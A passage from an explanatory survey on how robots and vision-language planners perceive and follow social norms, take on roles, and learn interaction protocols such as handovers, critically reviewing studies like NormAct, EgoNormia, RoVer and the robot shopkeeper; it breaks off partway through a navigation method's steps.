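| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Gemini followed the norm almost as often when given only the relevant facts as when given the rule, so it must already have learned most of these norms. Poor perception can't fully explain its failures either, because hints such as "Please follow traffic rules" doubled its compliance without describing anything in the picture. In many scenes, then, Gemini detected enough to behave properly but didn't use that information. The main weakness seems to lie between perceiving the scene and selecting the norm, where the model doesn't pick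 out the fact that should change its plan unless prompted.

Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that these planners have more trouble finding the relevant visual evidence than getting access to norms. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion somewhat. First, the people who wrote the descriptions had already decided which facts mattered, and for the bedroom task they added that the robot should consider whether to enter. A neutral inventory of the room might have helped much less. Second, nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms suited the scene, so the poor result for retrieval may partly reflect a poor search.

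NormPredictor named the right norm in 67.3% of the scenes, but its 1,100 training images showed the same eleven tasks as the test. It is unknown whether NormPredictor could recognise norms in other tasks.

A model that has the right norm still has to fit it into the plan. A language model was used to classify the failures of all three planners. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without a hint to 12.5% with the rule stated, but failures in which the planner gave up either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The classification is rough, since it matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 120 cases, but the table shows the same problem. With the relevant facts described, Gemini followed the norm three times as often as without help but reached the goal less often.

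NormAct is also a simplified test. The scenes are synthetic, each lasts at most three rounds of planning, and picking up a mop takes a single command, with no need to control an arm. A real robot would have to cope with bad lighting and a gripper that slips.

The researchers also chose the norms. Households differ on whether a guest should wash the bowl. The scores therefore measure agreement with the researchers' rules, which may differ from those of a particular home. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

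### Evidence from real scenes and other cultures

Older tests had already suggested that models can recognize more norms than they apply. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, gave five models short stories about familiar norms, such as keeping one's place in a line. GPT-4o, which is older than any model in NormAct, correctly answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories. The five models did worse overall when given the stories as comic strips. In NormAct, where the models were not asked about norms, the three newer models waited properly in the queue in only 9.3% of trials.

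*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 real video clips filmed from a participant's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The best answer is to get to dry ground first. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right reason on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. The human score is probably high partly because two people had to agree on each answer before it went into the test, and the researchers settled disagreements.

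When Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions, they attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25% to misperceiving the scene. NormAct also found that perception isn't the main problem, but the errors differ somewhat. EgoNormia's questions ask for the most appropriate action, which works like a permanent category hint because it signals that a norm is at stake. Its models instead misjudge which actions are sensible and which norm should take priority.

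Retrieval barely helped in NormAct but was more useful in EgoNormia, where GPT-4o improved from 39.8% to 49.2% when given the five most similar examples from the rest of the test, and only to 41.3% with random examples. This is probably because EgoNormia retrieved answers to comparable situations, whereas NormAct retrieved general norms. NormAct also based its search on the instruction, the visible objects and the location, so a search for "parcel, counter, people" might not return anything about queues.

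EgoNormia also supports the suspicion that NormAct's descriptions helped because people had chosen which facts to include. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced the video with a detailed description generated by another model, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%. The comparison isn't exact, since Gemini still had the image in NormAct, but it suggests that a description is useful only if it includes the detail on which the norm depends.

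The social meaning of a scene can depend on a tiny detail. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries, with the images in each pair differing only in a culturally relevant detail. For example, a plate decorated with four koi is an offensive gift in Japan, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three koi is unremarkable. The model has to classify each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. Random guessing would get 11% of pairs right. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%.

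With written descriptions instead of images, these scores rose to 40.8% and 45.3%. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is the greater obstacle, since the models still failed on most pairs. Yet GPT-5.2's score doubled when details such as the number of koi were given in text, so it must also have missed a good deal in the images.

Perception matters more when people are moving. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 short scenes from recordings of robots on a university campus, with an average of six or seven people in view. Its 4,968 questions cover where the people were, how they were moving, and whether and how they were interacting with the robot. A robot needs to know all of this to choose a path around them.

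At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and a model's score is the probability that its answer matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. Because people often disagreed, always giving the most popular answer would score only 0.74. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.62, slightly above the average person's 0.60 but below the 0.64 of a simple program that applied hand-written rules to the pedestrians' positions.

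The models had the most trouble with the basic spatial questions. The best model scored 0.56 on these, while the most popular answers scored 0.71. On the social questions, the corresponding scores were 0.66 and 0.76. These weaknesses carry over to later steps. GPT-4o scored 0.35 on the social questions when it answered them in isolation and 0.47 when it could build on its earlier answers, including those about position and movement. A robot in a crowd may fail to work out who is walking towards whom, which is a more basic failure than seeing a running tap in a quiet kitchen and ignoring it.

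### When the situation is still unclear

All these tests provide the evidence from the start, but a real encounter unfolds over several seconds, and the robot may have to act before it knows what somebody wants. Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, with a rubbish bin on wheels in a university café. Over five days, a researcher at a nearby table secretly steered the bin towards people, sometimes deliberately interrupting their conversations. Of 106 approaches, 42 ended with someone throwing rubbish into the bin and 64 with the robot leaving people who showed no interest.

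The researchers used the recordings to develop a two-stage system. A small program first checks for a shift in someone's gaze, or for the robot coming within 1.2 metres of a person who hasn't looked up. The system sends a short video clip to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only when one of these happens. The model describes what the person did, estimates whether they want the robot's service, and chooses to approach, leave or "probe", which means moving in the person's general direction and waiting for a clearer sign. The system made 129 calls to the model on the 30 encounters set aside for testing, whereas asking about every visible person every two seconds would have taken 487.

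In the 108 usable clips with a gaze shift, only 60% of the model's descriptions were correct, but it chose a suitable action in 73% or 74%, depending on how the researchers combined its answers. A model can miss a brief glance and still correctly infer that a person who keeps eating doesn't want the robot. It can also fall back on probing when its interpretation is uncertain, but the expert approved of only about half of these probes.

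Bu and colleagues ran the system only on recordings, so people never reacted to its choices. They did not compare it with a simple strategy such as always probing, and the one expert who judged the results had also helped label the original data. The recordings do suggest that a robot does not need to catch every cue, because people tended to repeat and exaggerate a signal that the robot had ignored, although by then they had already had to dismiss the robot once.

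## Adopting the roles that norms assign

Every customer in the café had equal authority over the rubbish robot, so anyone could send it away, but on a hospital ward some people have more authority than others. A robot there may correctly perceive that a man beside a patient's bed wants it to leave, but whether it has to depends on who he is and what the robot is there to do.

### Roles, tasks, skills and status

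A *role* is a position in an activity or group, such as owner, helper or tutor, that carries its own duties and permissions. A tutor has to explain things, may correct the pupil and must not give away the exam answers. These duties and permissions come with the position, so a substitute tutor has them from the first lesson.

A role is different from a task, a skill or a status. A task ends when the work is done, but a robot that has delivered clean sheets to room 12 is still the ward's courier. A skill is something the robot can do, and being able to give injections doesn't mean it is allowed to. Status is a person's standing in the eyes of others, and people keep it from one activity to the next. A famous surgeon who visits her father on a ward where she doesn't work still has high status, but her role there is visitor.

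Researchers distinguish role from status differently. Huang and Mutlu's definition, which Thompson and colleagues collected, lists "supervisor" under status and "speaker" under roles. *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (Wen, Han and Williams, 2022) treats supervisor and subordinate as roles. A supervisor usually has both a role and a status, but the role is more useful to a robot because it determines which instructions the supervisor may give, and to whom. A robot that relied on status would obey a surgeon even on wards where the surgeon has no authority over it.

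### Who may tell a hospital robot to leave

Wen and colleagues write a norm that depends on roles as

C ∧ Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b) ⇒ D Act

Here C is the context, Rel is a relationship in which agents a and b have the stated roles, and D marks the action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. In the paper's example, the robot is a student's teacher and the student is taking an exam, so the robot is forbidden to give the student an answer.

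The same form fits a hospital. Suppose that someone says "please leave the room" to one of two identical robots. One is delivering sheets. A nurse has told the other to watch a patient who tends to fall when he gets up alone. The ward might have these norms:

| Who asks | Robot delivering sheets | Robot watching the patient |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | Must leave | Must stay and call the nurse |
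| The patient's nurse | Must leave | Must leave |
| A visitor | May leave and return later | Must stay |
| A surgeon from another ward | May leave and return later | Must stay |

The words and the robot are the same in every cell. A hospital could decide some cells differently, especially the patient's, since a patient may have the right to refuse to be watched. Context can also override the roles. If the room is on fire, the robot should get out of the way no matter who asks.

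Wen and colleagues built a program that applies norms that assign roles. It stores relationships as a network in which each link between two agents has one or more pairs of roles. When somebody gives the robot a command, the program searches for norms that forbid the action and checks whether their contexts and roles match its stored information.

A person with two roles is a hard case for this program. If the nurse falls ill and becomes a patient on her own ward, her link to the robot could carry both roles. The program could match norms for each role, but it cannot tell whether she is speaking as a nurse or a patient, while her colleagues would know that she is off duty.

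### Recognising, taking on and changing a role

A robot needs to recognise people's roles, take on a role of its own, and sometimes change roles during a task. It can have one of these abilities without the others.

Wen and colleagues entered the relationships into their program themselves, so it doesn't recognise roles. On a real ward, a uniform would help the robot identify a nurse, but only the staff rota would show whether she is responsible for this patient. The robot that refused Jake's request to discard an object likewise needed information that he wasn't the owner.

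Taking on a role means doing what it requires without waiting for a command. The robot watching the patient should call the nurse when he sits up. The courier must be able to change roles for a few minutes if it finds somebody lying in the corridor, and get help before it delivers the sheets.

Much of the experimental work on adopting and changing roles concerns a simpler pair, leader and follower. Liu and Zhang (2017), in *Systems of natural-language-facilitated human-robot cooperation*, describe voice-controlled robots as the extreme case, in which the human leader does all the thinking and the robot does all the physical work. When both partners are "cooperators", they share the thinking and the physical work.

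### Moving a table together

In *The role of roles*, Mörtl, Lawitzky and colleagues (2012) had 18 people each move a 44-kilogram table on ball casters through a cluttered laboratory with a human-sized robot. The person held one end and the robot held the other. Both knew the route, so the role determined how much of the pushing and pulling each partner did, not where the table went.

Steering requires forces from both ends, but either partner can push the table along its length. The researchers described the robot's share of this effort with a number α between −1 and 1. If the table needs a force F along its length, the person supplies (1 − α)F/2 and the robot supplies (1 + α)F/2. At α = 0 they each supply half the force, and at α = 1 the robot supplies all of it. If the table needs 40 newtons and α is 0.5, the person supplies 10 and the robot 30.

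Each participant tried three schemes. In the constant scheme, α stayed at 0. In the smooth scheme, α began at −1, and the robot gradually increased its effort as long as the person pushed in the expected direction or hardly pushed. If the person pushed the other way, the robot reduced its effort. When the person pushed lightly, the robot took ten seconds to go from the least effort to the most, but an opposing push of 20 newtons would reverse that in 2.5 seconds. The stepwise scheme used similar signals but moved between three fixed levels of effort.

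Participants finished fastest and did the least physical work with the smooth scheme. They did the most physical work with the stepwise scheme, which they found less comfortable than the other two and less predictable than the constant one.

Mörtl and colleagues conclude that the smooth scheme was objectively better but that people preferred the constant role. The evidence for that preference is weak. The significant questionnaire differences they report all involve the stepwise scheme, so participants may have disliked sudden changes without minding gradual ones, which they usually didn't consciously notice.

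Under the smooth scheme the robot spent most of its time near maximum effort, whereas under the constant scheme it always did half the work. The participants may have finished sooner because the robot did more of the work, not because it adapted its role. A fourth scheme with α fixed at 1 could have distinguished between these explanations.

Under the smooth scheme, the robot also takes it as consent when the person stops pushing. This is reasonable when both partners have agreed on the route, but it would be riskier if the person had stopped because a child had run in front of the table.

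Newer robots carry loads while walking, which makes a slow follower dangerous. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes an analysis by Wu and colleagues of one humanoid robot following another with a shared load. It reports that a 54-kilogram follower had about 0.72 seconds to take its next step when the leader moved at 0.1 metres per second. In simulation the follower took about 1.3 seconds, and the leader fell over. The survey adds that in this kind of control the leader doesn't change its plan when the follower meets an obstacle. A person who led like that would be failing at the role, because a leader has duties to the follower too.

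*Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) presents COLA, a learned control model that lets a humanoid robot help a person carry boxes and stretchers. The robot infers which way to go from the person's pushes and pulls, then keeps going that way by itself. It resists a steady push on its torso to keep its balance, but tends to follow a smaller force on its hand. It therefore treats only some pushes as instructions, based on where the force acts rather than who is pushing.

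### Learning a role by swapping places

Human teams often train by swapping jobs so that each member learns what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with 36 people and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed, while others preferred to place all three first. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a policy that differed from the participant's preference.

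Half of the method teaches the robot about the person's role. Training took place in a virtual workshop. In a normal round, the robot drilled and recorded what the person did in each situation, then used these records to estimate the probabilities of the person's next move. The two then swapped roles. The person drilled while the robot placed screws according to those probabilities, and the robot's reward function gained a fixed bonus for each drilling action the person chose. The robot then computed a new policy, which represented its own role.

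A comparison group kept the same jobs throughout and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad. After training, participants specified what the robot should do at each stage. The robot's policy matched 96% of these choices in the group that swapped roles and 75% in the group that gave ratings. The role-swapping group also trusted the robot more to do the right thing at the right time, with an average score of 3.84 out of 5, compared with 2.82 in the ratings group.

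All participants then did the job with the real robot. Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly they worked only for the 20 who wanted to place one screw while Abbie drilled another. Person and robot moved at the same time for an average of 5.44 seconds after swapping and 3.18 seconds after ratings, which is 71% longer after swapping. People who had swapped waited an average of 7.19 seconds, compared with 10.17 for those who had given ratings. The paper reports this as a 41% decrease, but these averages give a decrease of 29%. The ratings group waited 41% longer than the swapping group.

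Swapping roles clearly worked better than rating, but the swap may not explain the whole difference, because a participant who took over the drilling also showed the robot exactly what to do, whereas a bad rating only ruled something out. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without the robot taking over the screws would have shown how much the swap added. The robot also learned only one part of a role, the order in which its partner wanted the work done. The task didn't test whether it knew what a driller isn't allowed to do.

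### Who assigns the roles

If roles can change during a job, somebody has to decide when. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, draws on systems that divide work according to the worker's fatigue or posture, each partner's capabilities, or the trust between them. These criteria help determine who is best placed to do something but not who is entitled to do it, so in the terms used here such systems mostly allocate tasks rather than roles.

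Robots can also take people's stated preferences into account when roles are decided. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants and a robot assembled two Tangram figures, pictures made from flat geometric pieces. In one condition, work was assigned to both partners on a screen. In the other, participants stated at least one preference in ordinary language and could then join in whenever they liked, while the system chose the robot's next job to suit the state of the work. This left the person's role largely open and required the robot to adapt to it.

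The experiment compares two conditions on completion time and "idle time", during which the participant's hand was still. Idle time is an imperfect measure of waiting because people also keep their hand still while working out where the next piece goes. The conditions differ both in who chooses the person's work and in whether the robot receives any preferences, so a difference in results wouldn't show which of these mattered.

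Another option is to let the person change the roles. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studies this with an AI partner instead of a robot, using "hand and brain" chess, in which the "brain" names a type of piece and the "hand" decides which piece of that type to move and where. Participants repeatedly switch between these roles. The paper warns that changes made by the machine can conflict with what the user wants and make the machine less predictable. Participants in the table experiment complained of unpredictability when the robot's role changed in steps. Yet Vianello, Ivaldi and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of role transitions and adaptation in human–cobot collaboration*, found little research on how people react when a collaborative robot changes role.

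### Giving the role as the reason

A robot that refuses a command can cite a rule or a role. Wen, Han and Williams compared these by showing 120 people online videos of a robot refusing improper requests. Each person saw four of the 16 videos. The robot either gave no reason, cited the rule and its context, cited its role, or combined the two. In one example, the robot's contextual reason was that the student was taking an exam, and its role-based reason was that "a good teacher should not give their student answers".

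On average, any of these reasons made viewers trust the robot's reliability and capability more than a bare refusal did. The most effective reason depended on the robot's role. A subordinate earned more trust by citing its role, and a teacher by citing the context. For a teammate, both reasons worked about equally well, and for a friend, neither affected trust.

The researchers' explanation is that some reasons leave out the fact that matters. When asked to tell Riley to take out the trash, the subordinate robot could answer that it was in the workplace, but that explains little to a viewer who doesn't know Riley is its supervisor. The teacher's appeal to its role has a different flaw, because it suggests that somebody who wasn't the student's teacher could hand over the answers.

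Each role appeared in only one story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the role from that of the request. The viewers also knew nothing about the roles beforehand. In a real office everybody knows who Riley is, so the role-based reason might add less.

The same problem arises outside roles. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues imagine Alice asking a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess his laptop password. If the robot answers only that its arms are too weak, Alice may conclude that a stronger robot would have helped. The researchers asked people to choose between responses to commands such as throwing hot coffee at someone, and concluded that a refusal should consistently include the moral reason, whether or not it mentions the robot's limits.

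Robots can also remind people of their own roles. *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication...* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes four online experiments in which 316 paid participants counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two old texts. Between the texts, participants watched a video of a robot. The robot told some that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" in return for payment, told others what "a good paid research participant" does, and only thanked a control group.

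The researchers expected the rule-based reminder to work better in such a short encounter, but it never did. Of 16 comparisons across the four experiments, 14 gave no good evidence that the type of message mattered. The role-based reminder improved accuracy in one experiment and attitudes to careful work in another. In the experiment where accuracy improved, participants had filled in a questionnaire about doing paid work well just before the second text, which may have prompted them to think about their role. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with so many tests, some findings may be false positives. There is little reason, then, to build a robot that always appeals to roles or always to rules, and it does better to name whichever fact made the act wrong.

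### Can a robot hold a role at all?

One objection to everything above is that a robot can't have a role if nobody can hold it to account. Whoever has a role owes duties to other people, who can demand an answer when those duties are neglected. A nurse who leaves a patient unattended has to explain herself and may lose her job, but a robot that does the same has no job to lose in that sense and can't compensate anyone. On this view, the robot only carries out tasks, and the role belongs to the nurse who sent it.

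Wen, Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people expect robots to behave ethically and blame them when they don't. But blaming a robot doesn't make it answerable, and may draw attention away from the hospital that deployed it. Confucian role ethics, the tradition behind both of Wen's studies, sets an even higher standard. Under it, people should reflect on their roles and become better through living them, and a program that looks up forbidden actions does neither.

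To hold a role, a robot may only need to perform it reliably and have a human who is responsible for it. A guide dog has a recognisable role, with duties that include refusing to lead its owner into traffic. Nobody expects the dog to justify its actions, because people are responsible for its training and use. A hospital courier robot could hold its role in the same way. Patients could rely on it to leave when asked, and complain to staff if it didn't.

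This works for duties to perform a task, but not for a duty to answer for what was done. A nurse who signs for a medicine vouches that the patient received the right dose, and a robot's record of the delivery can support her signature but not replace it. In such roles, the robot can do some of the work, but a person must remain answerable.

The responsible person must also be able to step in. A nurse in charge of twelve monitoring robots who learns of a fall only from the morning's log is responsible in name only. Reliable performance, the other half of the reply, isn't yet secure either. The planners in NormAct followed an unstated norm in only about a quarter of trials, a rate few wards would accept from a courier.

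## Interaction protocols and how robots acquire them

A hospital courier robot that knows its role and follows every norm of the ward still has to hand a nurse a box of medicine. To do this, the robot and the nurse need an *interaction protocol*, an ordered pattern of moves that partners expect of each other, with signals, timing and ways to recover from errors. In *Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans*, Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues (2014) list roles, turns, timing and exchange mechanisms among the parts of a protocol.

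In an interaction protocol, each partner has to expect the other's next move. When a robot hands a nurse a box, it loosens its grip because it expects her to take the weight, and she takes the weight because she expects the robot to let go. Without those expectations, the box falls or they both pull at it. A robot can follow a norm alone, such as by leaving Casey's mug on the desk at night when the office is empty, even if Casey doesn't know the robot exists.

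Many details of a protocol are arbitrary. It hardly matters whether the nurse nods or says "got it", as long as the robot waits for the signal she gives. But a protocol can turn into a norm. If everybody on the ward says "got it" and relies on hearing it, the staff may start to object to a colleague who doesn't say it.

### Handing over a screwdriver

Suppose a robot arm gives a power screwdriver to a worker at a bench. The handover has five steps, and each partner has to notice something at every step.

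| Step | What the robot must detect | What the worker must detect | Repair if the step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | The worker is within reach and has a free hand | The robot is coming to her, not passing by | The robot stops at a distance and waits |
| Signal | She has looked at the tool or held out her hand | The robot is offering the tool, not just carrying it | The robot repeats the offer once, in words |
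| Reach | Where her hand is heading | Where the tool will stop and which end to take | The robot holds still and lets her close the gap |
| Grip transfer | Her fingers are round the handle and she is taking the weight | The robot still has hold of the tool | The robot keeps its grip and takes the weight back |
| Release | The tool moves with her hand | The robot has let go | If the fingers stick, the robot stops moving and opens them again |

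None of the repairs in the table works for a dropped screwdriver, so the robot has to get the handover right. If the screwdriver weighs 1.5 kilograms, a force sensor in the robot's wrist reads about 15 newtons while the robot carries all of the weight, and the reading falls as the worker lifts. If the robot opens its fingers at 12 newtons, she is carrying only a fifth of the weight and may drop the screwdriver. If the robot waits for zero, it may never let go, because she may be waiting to feel its grip loosen before she takes the full weight. The reading also falls if the screwdriver catches on the edge of the bench, so the robot should check where her fingers are too.

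A pause is ambiguous because the worker may reach for the screwdriver and then turn to answer a colleague. The robot can hold still for a few seconds, since pushing the tool towards her would treat her as slow and driving off would treat the pause as a refusal. If she still hasn't taken the screwdriver, the robot can lay it on the bench with the handle towards her, so that she doesn't have to do anything more.

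### Writing a protocol and checking it

A designer can write out such a sequence in advance. *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues, 2018) presents RoVer, a tool for doing this. The designer assembles an interaction from ready-made blocks such as "Greeter", "Ask", "Handoff", "Wait" and "Farewell". Blocks can run in parallel, so the robot can speak while it hands something over. The designer links the blocks with arrows, which the robot follows depending on whether the person is ready, busy or unavailable.

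RoVer translates the drawing into a *transition system*, a map of every state the interaction can be in and every move that leads from one state to another. A program called a model checker then searches the map for paths that break a norm. Porfirio and colleagues wrote the norms in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The rule against interrupting people, for example, is

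G (human speaking → ¬ robot speaking)

where G means "in every state", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Another operator, F, means "at some point from now on", so "F Farewell" requires the robot to say goodbye eventually.

Their main example is a robot that delivers a package. In an early draft, the robot greets the recipient, confirms the person's name and hands over the package with a remark. The checker finds several faults:

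- The robot never says goodbye.
- If the recipient ignores the greeting, the robot can greet them again and again. Staff on one hospital ward had found a real delivery robot disruptive because of how it sought attention.
- "Handoff" makes the robot look at the package, while "Remark" makes it glance from side to side as people do when they talk. It can't do both.

The designer gives priority to looking at the package and adds a farewell, with a "Wait" block running alongside it. But "Wait" prompts the person to speak, so the robot may now interrupt their reply with its goodbye, violating a norm that the draft had followed. In the final design, the robot waits silently, and if the recipient is too busy to take the package, it stands by until they speak to it.

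Automatic checking is useful because people easily overlook such side effects, but it can only test a design against norms that somebody has written down. The norms in the delivery example concern speech, gaze and the order of events, so a design could pass every check and the robot could still let go of the package too early. RoVer also checks every possible sequence of events, however unlikely, so it raises false alarms.

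Porfirio and colleagues tested RoVer with nine students, who each designed a robot to greet visitors and answer questions at the entrance to a university building. Five then saw the checker's report on their design, while the other four searched for violations using a printed list of norms. The students with the report judged more accurately how many errors they had made. The average gap between perceived and actual errors, adjusted for the complexity of the design, was 0.13 with the report and 0.31 without it. The students with the report also found errors easier to locate and understand.

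However, they did not produce significantly better designs, work faster or report less effort. The researchers had switched the checker off before the students began their repairs, so the students could not see whether a change had worked or caused a new violation. In normal use, RoVer updates its feedback as the designer works. With nine participants, the study could also easily have missed a real improvement.

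Designs made with one such tool are hard to reuse in another. In *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt attribute this to a lack of common standards for building and validating these tools.

### Copying two people

A designer who writes a protocol by hand has to foresee what people will do. Recording people who already know the protocol avoids some of that work. *Data-Driven HRI* (Liu, 2017) describes a shopkeeper robot that Liu, Dylan Glas, Takayuki Kanda and Hiroshi Ishiguro trained on such recordings. They set up a camera shop in a laboratory and recorded 178 interactions between people playing customers and shopkeepers. Ceiling sensors tracked where people stood and walked, and phones turned their speech into text.

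In a sample of 400 utterances, the software transcribed 53% correctly, made small mistakes in 30% and produced nonsense in 17%. To deal with these errors, the researchers grouped similar shopkeeper utterances and picked a typical one from each group for the robot to speak. They also grouped walking routes and stopping places, and described the positions of customer and shopkeeper with a few standard formations, such as standing face to face or presenting a product. A classifier then learned which of 467 shopkeeper actions, each a combination of speech and position, should follow a given customer action.

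Seventeen new customers tried the robot. A coder judged 84.8% of its actions appropriate, although the phones had correctly recognized only 76.8% of what the customers said. The robot did better than its speech recognition because the recordings it learned from contained the same errors. For example, the software often wrote "scammer" for "camera", and the classifier had learned to treat the two words as synonyms. A comparison system that copied the single most similar recorded moment, without any grouping, did worse than its speech recognition.

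In a separate test on the recordings, the classifier picked the same action as the human shopkeeper 26% of the time. This figure is low partly because the test counted "5X optical zoom" and "it has 5 times optical zoom" as different actions.

Liu sorted the robot's 201 inappropriate actions by cause. The most common, with 54 cases, was customers doing something rare or absent in the recordings, such as comparing two cameras. Speech recognition caused another 44. The 23 errors caused by a lack of memory are more revealing about protocols. The robot chose each action from the current moment, so it could offer help, hear that the customer wanted to browse alone, and then offer help again. Each offer resembled something a human shopkeeper had done, but the second came at the wrong point in the sequence. RoVer's test included the norm that a robot should never greet the same person twice. Liu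 later gave the robot shopkeeper a record of the interaction so far. This version also learned to recognise when a customer had yielded the turn, so that it could take the initiative.

People also don't treat a robot quite as they treat a person. Customers had usually said "excuse me" to call the human shopkeeper over before asking a question. With the robot, they often asked from across the room, and it sometimes came over without answering. They also asked it to repeat itself when its synthetic voice was unclear. It had never learned to do this because the human shopkeepers had been easy to understand.

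*Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning* (Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda) reviewed the same trials, including those with the comparison system, and concluded that this gap comes from the method itself. People don't make the robot's mistakes with each other, so recordings of people contain no examples of how to repair them. In one kind of error, a customer thanked the robot for an answer and walked towards another camera, and the robot said goodbye. Some customers who were still browsing then followed the normal protocol for a goodbye and left the shop.

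In Robohub's *Robot's Delight* (2017), Glas writes that the robots learned only from example data, with no need for a designer or programmer. This is true of the dialogue rules, but the researchers chose the standard formations and the number of speech groups, and they told participants not to haggle or invent facts about the cameras. Glas also describes an android travel agent, ERICA, that learned which utterances tend to occur in the same conversations and used the resulting topics to answer ambiguous questions such as "how much does this package cost?"

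Robots can also learn physical protocols from recordings of two people. *A system for learning continuous human robot interactions from human human demonstrations* (2017) describes a robot that learned joint assembly from motion capture of two people. It adjusted its movements when its partner worked at a different speed or handed over an object in a different place. Bütepage (2019), in *Imitating by generating*, trained a robot on handshakes, waves and two kinds of fist bump, using recordings of human pairs and of people with a robot. Predicting the partner's movement was important for success in the experiments, since a robot that only reacts to a hand reaches the handshake late.

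In *Autonomous Human-Robot Interaction via Operator Imitation* (2025), a person operates a robot by remote control while it interacts with someone else, and the robot learns from the operator's commands. The paper uses this method instead of recordings of human pairs because many robots have bodies too unlike ours. Recordings of these sessions show how people behave towards a robot, and they could include how the operator recovers when something goes wrong. The work covers interactions without contact, such as following a person or expressing a mood, so it doesn't show whether the method would suit a handover.

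### Agreeing on signals during the work

Partners who have no protocol can sometimes make one. Vollmer and colleagues studied this with pairs of people in separate rooms. The "architect" had a picture of a structure made of toy blocks, and the "builder" had 12 blocks but no picture. The architect could watch the builder's table from above and press ten unlabelled buttons, each of which displayed a symbol on the builder's screen. Neither player knew what any symbol meant, and the architect didn't know what the symbols looked like.

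The participants expected to fail, but they built the right structure in 13 of 17 games, taking 18 minutes on average. Architects tried signals for colours, sizes, places and instructions, but most successful pairs ended up agreeing on little more than "yes", "no" and "finished".

For the first four minutes of one game, the architect kept changing what the buttons meant, and the builder misunderstood them. The architect then pressed all the buttons at once, apparently to start again, and from then on used one button for "yes" and another for "no". The builder had fully understood this by the twelfth minute. At 19 minutes the architect pressed all the buttons again, this time to say that the structure was finished, and the builder understood the new meaning from the signal's place in the game.

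Success depended largely on how the builder offered blocks. Builders who settled on offering one block at a time succeeded in 13 of 14 games, while those who kept offering several at once failed in all three. When only one block is on offer, almost any signal can be read as yes or no to that block, whereas a signal in response to four blocks could mean many things. Builders can also work out which signal means "no" by trying out positions for a block. Most positions are wrong, so the signal that appears more often is probably "no".

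The players chose their own strategies, so the better builders may have been better at the game in other ways. Some were also playing for the second time. The only failure among the careful builders came when the architect noticed a misplaced block but waited until the rest was complete to point it out. The architect used a new signal, which the builder took to mean "finished".

Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a robot could use the builder's method by offering one option at a time and testing which interpretation of the replies fits the history of the interaction. Their experiment involved only people. Some of the same researchers had separately worked on a robot that learned an arrangement of objects from spoken instructions it did not understand at first. Flowers Team's *Architect Builder Problem* describes a version of the game for artificial agents.

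*Pragmatic frames*, an idea from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, help explain why offering one block works. A frame is a familiar structure for an interaction that marks which part of it matters for learning. According to *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction* (2025), frames let a robot attend only to that part. Partners who share a language also keep adjusting their protocol. In *Learning to communicate about shared procedural abstractions*, McCarthy (2021) studied people who solved assembly problems together and could refer either to single blocks or to larger structures. A fixed vocabulary would hinder them, because they may not yet have a word for what they are building.

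Joint construction suits signals that do little harm when they go wrong. A worker and a robot could settle on a tap on the arm to mean "next part" after a few misunderstandings. They shouldn't have to work out by trial and error when the robot will let go of a heavy tool, so a designer should write and test that step beforehand. Recordings are most useful for teaching a robot the many ways people phrase a request or hold out a hand.

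### Passing people in a shared space

Two people who meet in a corridor also follow a protocol, since each expects the other to make some room. ORCA, a common collision-avoidance method for robots, builds in this expectation. It calculates the smallest change in relative velocity that would prevent a collision and assigns half to each party. If a robot and a pedestrian need a sideways change of 0.4 metres per second, the robot supplies 0.2 and relies on the pedestrian for the rest.

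Avoiding a collision isn't enough to avoid being rude, because a robot can pass between a photographer and her subject without touching either. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, address this by dividing the work between geometry and a vision-language model. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, goes through these steps:

1. It detects people and obstacles with a camera and a laser scanner, and predicts where the people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds.
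2. It plans several collision-free paths to its goal, including detours, and keeps three to six that differ clearly.
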